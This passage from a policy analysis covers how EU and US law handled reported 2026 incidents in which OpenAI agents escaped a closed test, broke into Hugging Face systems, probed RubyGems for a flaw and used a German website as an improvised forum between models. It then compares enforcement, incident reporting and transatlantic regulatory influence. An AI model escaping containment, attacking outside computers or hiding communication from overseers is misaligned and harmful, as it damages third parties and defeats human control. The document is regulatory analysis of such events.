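It is harder to decide which incidents count as serious. The definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that injures nobody might count as harm to property, or as a breach of rights if it exposes personal data, but a company could argue that it is neither. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is more specific and gives companies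 five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two other incidents that the company did not formally report. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other took place in May and involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed it in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information.

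Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, which seems plausible. The vague definition makes a narrow reading easier to defend, and it also means that the company with the most to lose from a report decides first whether to file one. The AI Office knew about RubyGems by mid-September, but only after outsiders had done the work.

### Does the Act cover a laboratory test?

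The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market. Huxiu argues that under these definitions, the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents might not apply to an unreleased model, however dangerous.

There are at least two ways around this. One depends on whether OpenAI had put Sol on the EU market before the breach. If it had, OpenAI was already the provider of one of the two models involved. Article 55 requires such a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. On this reading, OpenAI's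 failure to contain Sol falls within the Commission's authority even though it happened during a test.

The other argument is weaker. It relies on the Act's research exemption not covering "testing in real world conditions", since Hugging Face's systems were real-world systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

Lawyers quoted in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) doubted that the Act covers testing at all. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, take a middle position, arguing that OpenAI had to report this breach but that companies may not have to report future ones. A breach by an unreleased model acting alone would be the obvious difficult case. Regulators should probably worry about that case most, because a company's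 newest models are usually its most capable and the ones it has had the least time to study.

The research exemption makes sense for a university group that trains a small model to study it, since such a group should not need a compliance department. It makes less sense for a company's tests that give a very capable model the chance to attack computers, because outsiders bear the risk if the test environment fails.

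### Requests, but no fines

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

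In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments they cannot escape, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor their use. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

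In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. The first question suggests that four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission still had no reliable count of incidents.

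Some reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described these exchanges as an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission had not announced any model evaluation, restriction or fine over the incidents. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. They thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the dispute over laboratory tests central to the case.

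Four months is short for a European investigation, and a court might overturn a rushed decision on an untested legal question. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the EU to follow up its requests with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, since the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

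### Forty people

The AI Office needs staff to check companies. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Either figure amounts to little more than one person for each of the more than 30 companies the office has to question.

On 31 July the Commission announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies, who should help a good deal if they have the right skills. The AI Office evidently had enough people to write to some 30 companies in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. The staff shortage will matter more if the Commission opens formal proceedings, because it will then have to check OpenAI's explanations against logs and source code while the company's lawyers contest each step.

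### What Washington could demand

No general federal law required OpenAI to tell the US government about the breach. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. A 2022 statute provides for reports within 72 hours from critical infrastructure organisations that suffer major cyberattacks, but not from the company whose software carried out the attack.

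Federal agencies can still demand information from a company once they know what to ask. The FTC, for example, can order companies to answer questions under oath without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions for children. It could use the same kind of order to ask about escaped agents. CAISI, the federal body with the most relevant expertise, can't require companies to answer.

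Prosecutors can demand records too, but the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Huxiu observes that a human who did what the models did would have committed a series of crimes. But an AI model cannot be charged, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to attack Hugging Face. The law is a poor fit for even serious carelessness in running a test.

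California's law on frontier models also helps little. Developers must report incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI and the state could argue for months about whether a hacking test is such an evaluation. Huxiu finds that California and Illinois cover development more than the AI Act does, through risk assessments of internal use in California and outside audits in Illinois, but that the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment.

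Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to five developers in October to ask about cases in which AI tools had acted in unintended ways. This question is broader than the AI Act's because it has no threshold of serious harm. A full answer from OpenAI would presumably have covered the German website and RubyGems, but the companies were free to give a partial answer or none.

The subpoena power that House Democrats gain in January has limits too. The House can hold a company in contempt for defying a subpoena, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years.

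Victims can also sue. Hugging Face had perhaps the clearest claim, but Huxiu reports that it worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of publicly seeking to hold it responsible. A separate lawsuit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and asks a court to stop them from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

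### Information, speed, stopping power and accountability

| | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Companies must report serious incidents and answer formal requests | No general duty to report; agencies can demand records case by case |
| Speed | First requests three weeks after the powers began; no formal proceedings by 6 December | Export controls took Anthropic's models offline at once in June |
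| Power to stop a model | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Can restrict foreigners' access to a model |
| Public accountability | Must publish fines; requests and replies are mostly confidential | Review framework is secret; hearings and lawsuits can make records public |

The EU has a clear advantage in getting information. OpenAI had a legal reason to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and the office could follow up without proving that anyone had broken the law. But the EU's advantage is smaller than one would expect from the statute, because the reporting duty did not produce reports of the two lesser incidents, which might have warned regulators earlier. According to Huxiu, outside investigators found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May and let training continue.

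The American example of speed involved a different problem, the feared misuse of a model already on sale. Neither the export controls nor the June order would have alerted US officials to a failed test inside a laboratory.

Neither government has a clear power to stop such a test, for example if OpenAI repeated it next week with an unreleased model. In serious cases the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains, but withdrawing Sol from Europe would cost OpenAI money without ending the test. The Commerce Department could try to bar OpenAI's foreign employees from the model, which would disrupt the company, but their American colleagues could continue the test. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend work on a model would fill this gap in the US, but the Act is still a bill, and a break-in at one company might not count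 as an imminent catastrophic risk.

The public has learned about the incidents mostly from the companies and independent researchers. According to the European Commission, the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The press has reported the AI Office's questions in outline, but the companies' answers remain confidential. A fine would reveal more, because the decision would be public. American officials have released even less about their reviews of frontier models, but a House committee could question OpenAI's executives in public as early as January.

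## How far each system reaches across the Atlantic

EU and US policy each affect AI companies with users on both sides of the Atlantic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has promised the European Commission that it will test its models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic, which makes Claude, to switch off its best models.

The leading developers are American and sell in Europe, so it is hard to judge either system by its results. If AI has done as little damage in the US as in Europe five years from now, the EU's rules may have achieved nothing, or they may have protected Americans too. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients given a new drug share it with the control group.

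The AI Act applies directly to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this direct application from the other ways European rules spread. A company may also follow the EU's rules where no law requires it to.

### One product or two

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can set rules for much of the world without asking other governments, because companies that have to obey it in Europe often find it cheaper to do the same everywhere. This happens under five conditions:

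- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for everyone else.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies this theory to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. It compares the cost of running two versions of a product with the cost of selling the European version everywhere. Suppose that each year a second version costs $30 million to maintain, and the European version costs an extra $1 per customer in checks and lost features. A company with 20 million customers outside Europe saves $10 million a year by selling them the European version, but one with 50 million saves $20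 million a year by maintaining two versions.

Making a separate version of a product for Europe is most expensive when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company then has to build almost everything twice. Safety testing of a frontier model is a fairly good example. The developer trains the model once, and testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same for one customer as for a billion. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is much easier to limit to Europe.

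Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to change products abroad in some high-risk fields, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, because lenders tend to operate in regional markets. They also thought developers of general-purpose models might build in some EU requirements to serve customers who sell in Europe. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a more limited effect.

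The predictions about high-risk systems cannot be tested until the duties for those systems begin in December 2027. Bradford's conditions hold only in part for general-purpose models, whose rules began to apply in August 2025. The market was large enough that most of the big American developers signed the Code of Practice instead of leaving. But the AI Office could not enforce the rules for the first year, and it still has few staff to enforce them.

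Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the models that developers sell in Europe and elsewhere. Earlier delays to European launches made the news, so a separate European version of a leading model probably would have too. But even if Americans and Europeans get the same model, EU rules may not have changed it. To show that they did, someone would need evidence that the developer ran a test or added a safeguard because of those rules and then kept it for Americans.

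The clearest recent case of Bradford's mechanism came from Washington. Anthropic could have obeyed the June export controls by blocking only foreigners, but the company said this would have meant checking every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Splitting the product was too hard, so Americans also lost access under a rule about foreigners.

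Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about the laws, but a government that can restrict the supply of the best models can affect other countries without passing any.

### Borrowing and parallel invention

The safety policies of American companies now resemble the EU's Code of Practice, but most of what they share predates the Code. Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, nearly two years before the Code came out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would require new safeguards, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

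The Code later required companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California required large developers to describe any thresholds they use. The regulators probably learned this approach from the companies.

European influence should be easier to spot where the Code calls for something companies were not already doing. Harmful manipulation is one of the four dangers the Code requires companies to examine. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own policy in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. It seems to have borrowed the category from the Code, although Google's researchers had already studied manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same Code, but METR does not list manipulation among the dangers covered by their main safety policies as of December 2025.

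METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a more direct sign of the Code's influence. This sample policy draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. It shows that the Code is useful to people who write such policies, but METR wrote it for an imaginary developer.

Public documents may also understate the EU's influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that companies submit their policies to the AI Office under the Code, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs. A change made to satisfy the AI Office might therefore appear only in a confidential report.

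*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills on frontier models with the EU's Code of Practice and two voluntary frameworks. All nine require or recommend that developers write a safety policy, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS attributes this overlap to "coevolution" between governments and companies, and finds that the state bills that passed were the ones closest to existing industry practice.

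The differences suggest that the states did not work from the European text. Their bills often use a higher computing threshold than the EU's, inspired by Biden's executive order. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harm such as violations of rights.

California's lawmakers knew about the European rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier safety bill, discusses the AI Act. But that is weak evidence that lawmakers copied the Act, especially since they could have drawn on policies that companies in the state had already published.

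Colorado's 2024 law is a more likely case of borrowing from the AI Act. Like the Act, it regulated "high-risk" systems and divided duties between developers and "deployers". But those duties never took effect, so the American law that most resembled the EU's has had little chance to influence anyone.

Countries outside the US have also been slow to copy the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar rules, though Peru had already passed two laws that follow the European pattern. Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) considers an alternative in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another.

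The EU may be learning from the US. In September 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU was working on a plan for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Those are the main ideas in Trump's June order. Virkkunen also argued that Americans often end up with safeguards like Europe's through state laws and court cases.

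### American pressure on European law

The US government has pressed the EU to change its digital laws since early 2025, but the AI Act was often not the main target. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* names the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as targets of tariff threats and diplomatic pressure. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the Digital Markets Act is the competition law that delayed Apple's AI features.

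| Date | American action | European law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warns in Paris against rules that "strangle" AI | AI rules in general, and the Digital Services Act |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objects to the draft Code of Practice | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and laws on digital services and markets |
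| December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from entering the US | Digital Services Act |

One of the five was Thierry Breton, who had been the commissioner in charge of the AI Act. But American officials objected to his role in the Digital Services Act, which they consider censorship. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

American companies attacked the AI Act more directly. In early 2025, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the draft Code's requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Google's Kent Walker called them a step in the wrong direction, according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels, which covers all digital law, rose by more than a third in two years to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory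 figures cited by PISM.

GZERO Media suggested that the criticism might be having an effect, since the Commission had just withdrawn the AI Liability Directive. Vance's speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission adopted its work programme, which dropped the directive, on the day he spoke and must have drafted the programme earlier. Months of corporate lobbying could still have contributed.

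### Did the pressure cause the 2026 amendment?

PISM makes the fullest case that US pressure led the EU to amend the AI Act. The US threatened high tariffs while European governments were worried about losing American military protection. Large American AI companies lobbied hardest for the amendment and, in PISM's view, gained the most from it. This gives the EU a motive to yield and the companies a motive to push, but it does not show that the Commission would have left the Act alone without that pressure.

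PISM also names several European causes. The Commission concluded from reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, both former Italian prime ministers, that regulation was costing companies too much. Both reports came out before Trump won the 2024 election. Poland and Denmark favoured deregulation. The technical standards were late, which would have been a serious problem even if the US president had been friendly.

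Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that Draghi also wanted to pause the high-risk rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asked whether the debate over a pause reflected American influence, but pointed out that the new Commission had taken office promising simpler rules.

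The content of the amendment is better evidence than anyone's motives. The US government and American companies had complained most specifically about the rules for general-purpose models. The amendment did not postpone those rules, and it strengthened the AI Office. It mainly eased requirements for makers of high-risk systems and machinery, and European manufacturers had their own reasons to want that relief.

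American pressure may have made the amendment easier to propose, and may have softened the Code while experts were drafting it. But the standards were late and the Commission was already committed to deregulation, which is enough to explain the delay. The case for American influence is stronger for some of the smaller changes, because the lack of standards did not make them necessary.

The amendment may make the AI Act less attractive for other governments to copy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already asked whether loosening the rules would damage the EU's credibility as a defender of digital rights. A government deciding whether to adopt the high-risk rules can now reasonably wait to see whether the EU applies them.

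### The dispute over international rules

Trump does not want other governments to regulate AI strictly either. "We oppose any form of robust regulation", he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. At the same meetings, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

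The US position has changed with the president. In September 2024, under Biden, the US and the EU signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. The Trump administration wants a different kind of international agreement on AI, and has been trying to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries feared for their freedom to regulate and objected to the draft's vague definitions.

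Finland and Norway have led the main European alternative. On 21 September 2026 they issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in response to models that had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. The appeal calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when models become dangerously capable.

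Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the appeal, although its demand for independent evaluation goes further than the AI Act. The number of countries backing it rose from 21 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) to 26 three days later (Perspektif, 2026, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*). The backers included Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the US or China. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the original list, which did not include France or Italy.

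In an October debate, MEPs broadly supported international cooperation but disagreed about how strictly to regulate companies (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who had steered the 2026 amendment through Parliament, said the EU had to talk to China too.

After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Commission hopes a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make an agreement easier to reach. Virkkunen is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Von der Leyen sees an opening in Congress but expects progress to take time. Brando Benifei, who chairs the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, also wants closer cooperation with Congress,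 according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election 'rebuke to Trump'* (2026).

Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, also see the Democrats as potential partners, but Congress cannot make a treaty with the Commission on its own, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must then approve them. A more realistic aim, if the Democrats can get past Trump's veto, is a law on testing or incident reports similar to the EU's, which would help regulators work together.

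Other governments are acting on AI without waiting for Washington. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies meeting in Paris on 9 November pledged to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents. Norway will make frontier model safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). China is working to set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as still a proposal.

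A monitoring body could start work without the US, but it would have no right to inspect American laboratories, where many of the most capable models are. It might get some information from the AI Office, which can demand documents from American companies that sell models in Europe. Those documents are mostly confidential, so the EU would first have to decide what it could legally share.
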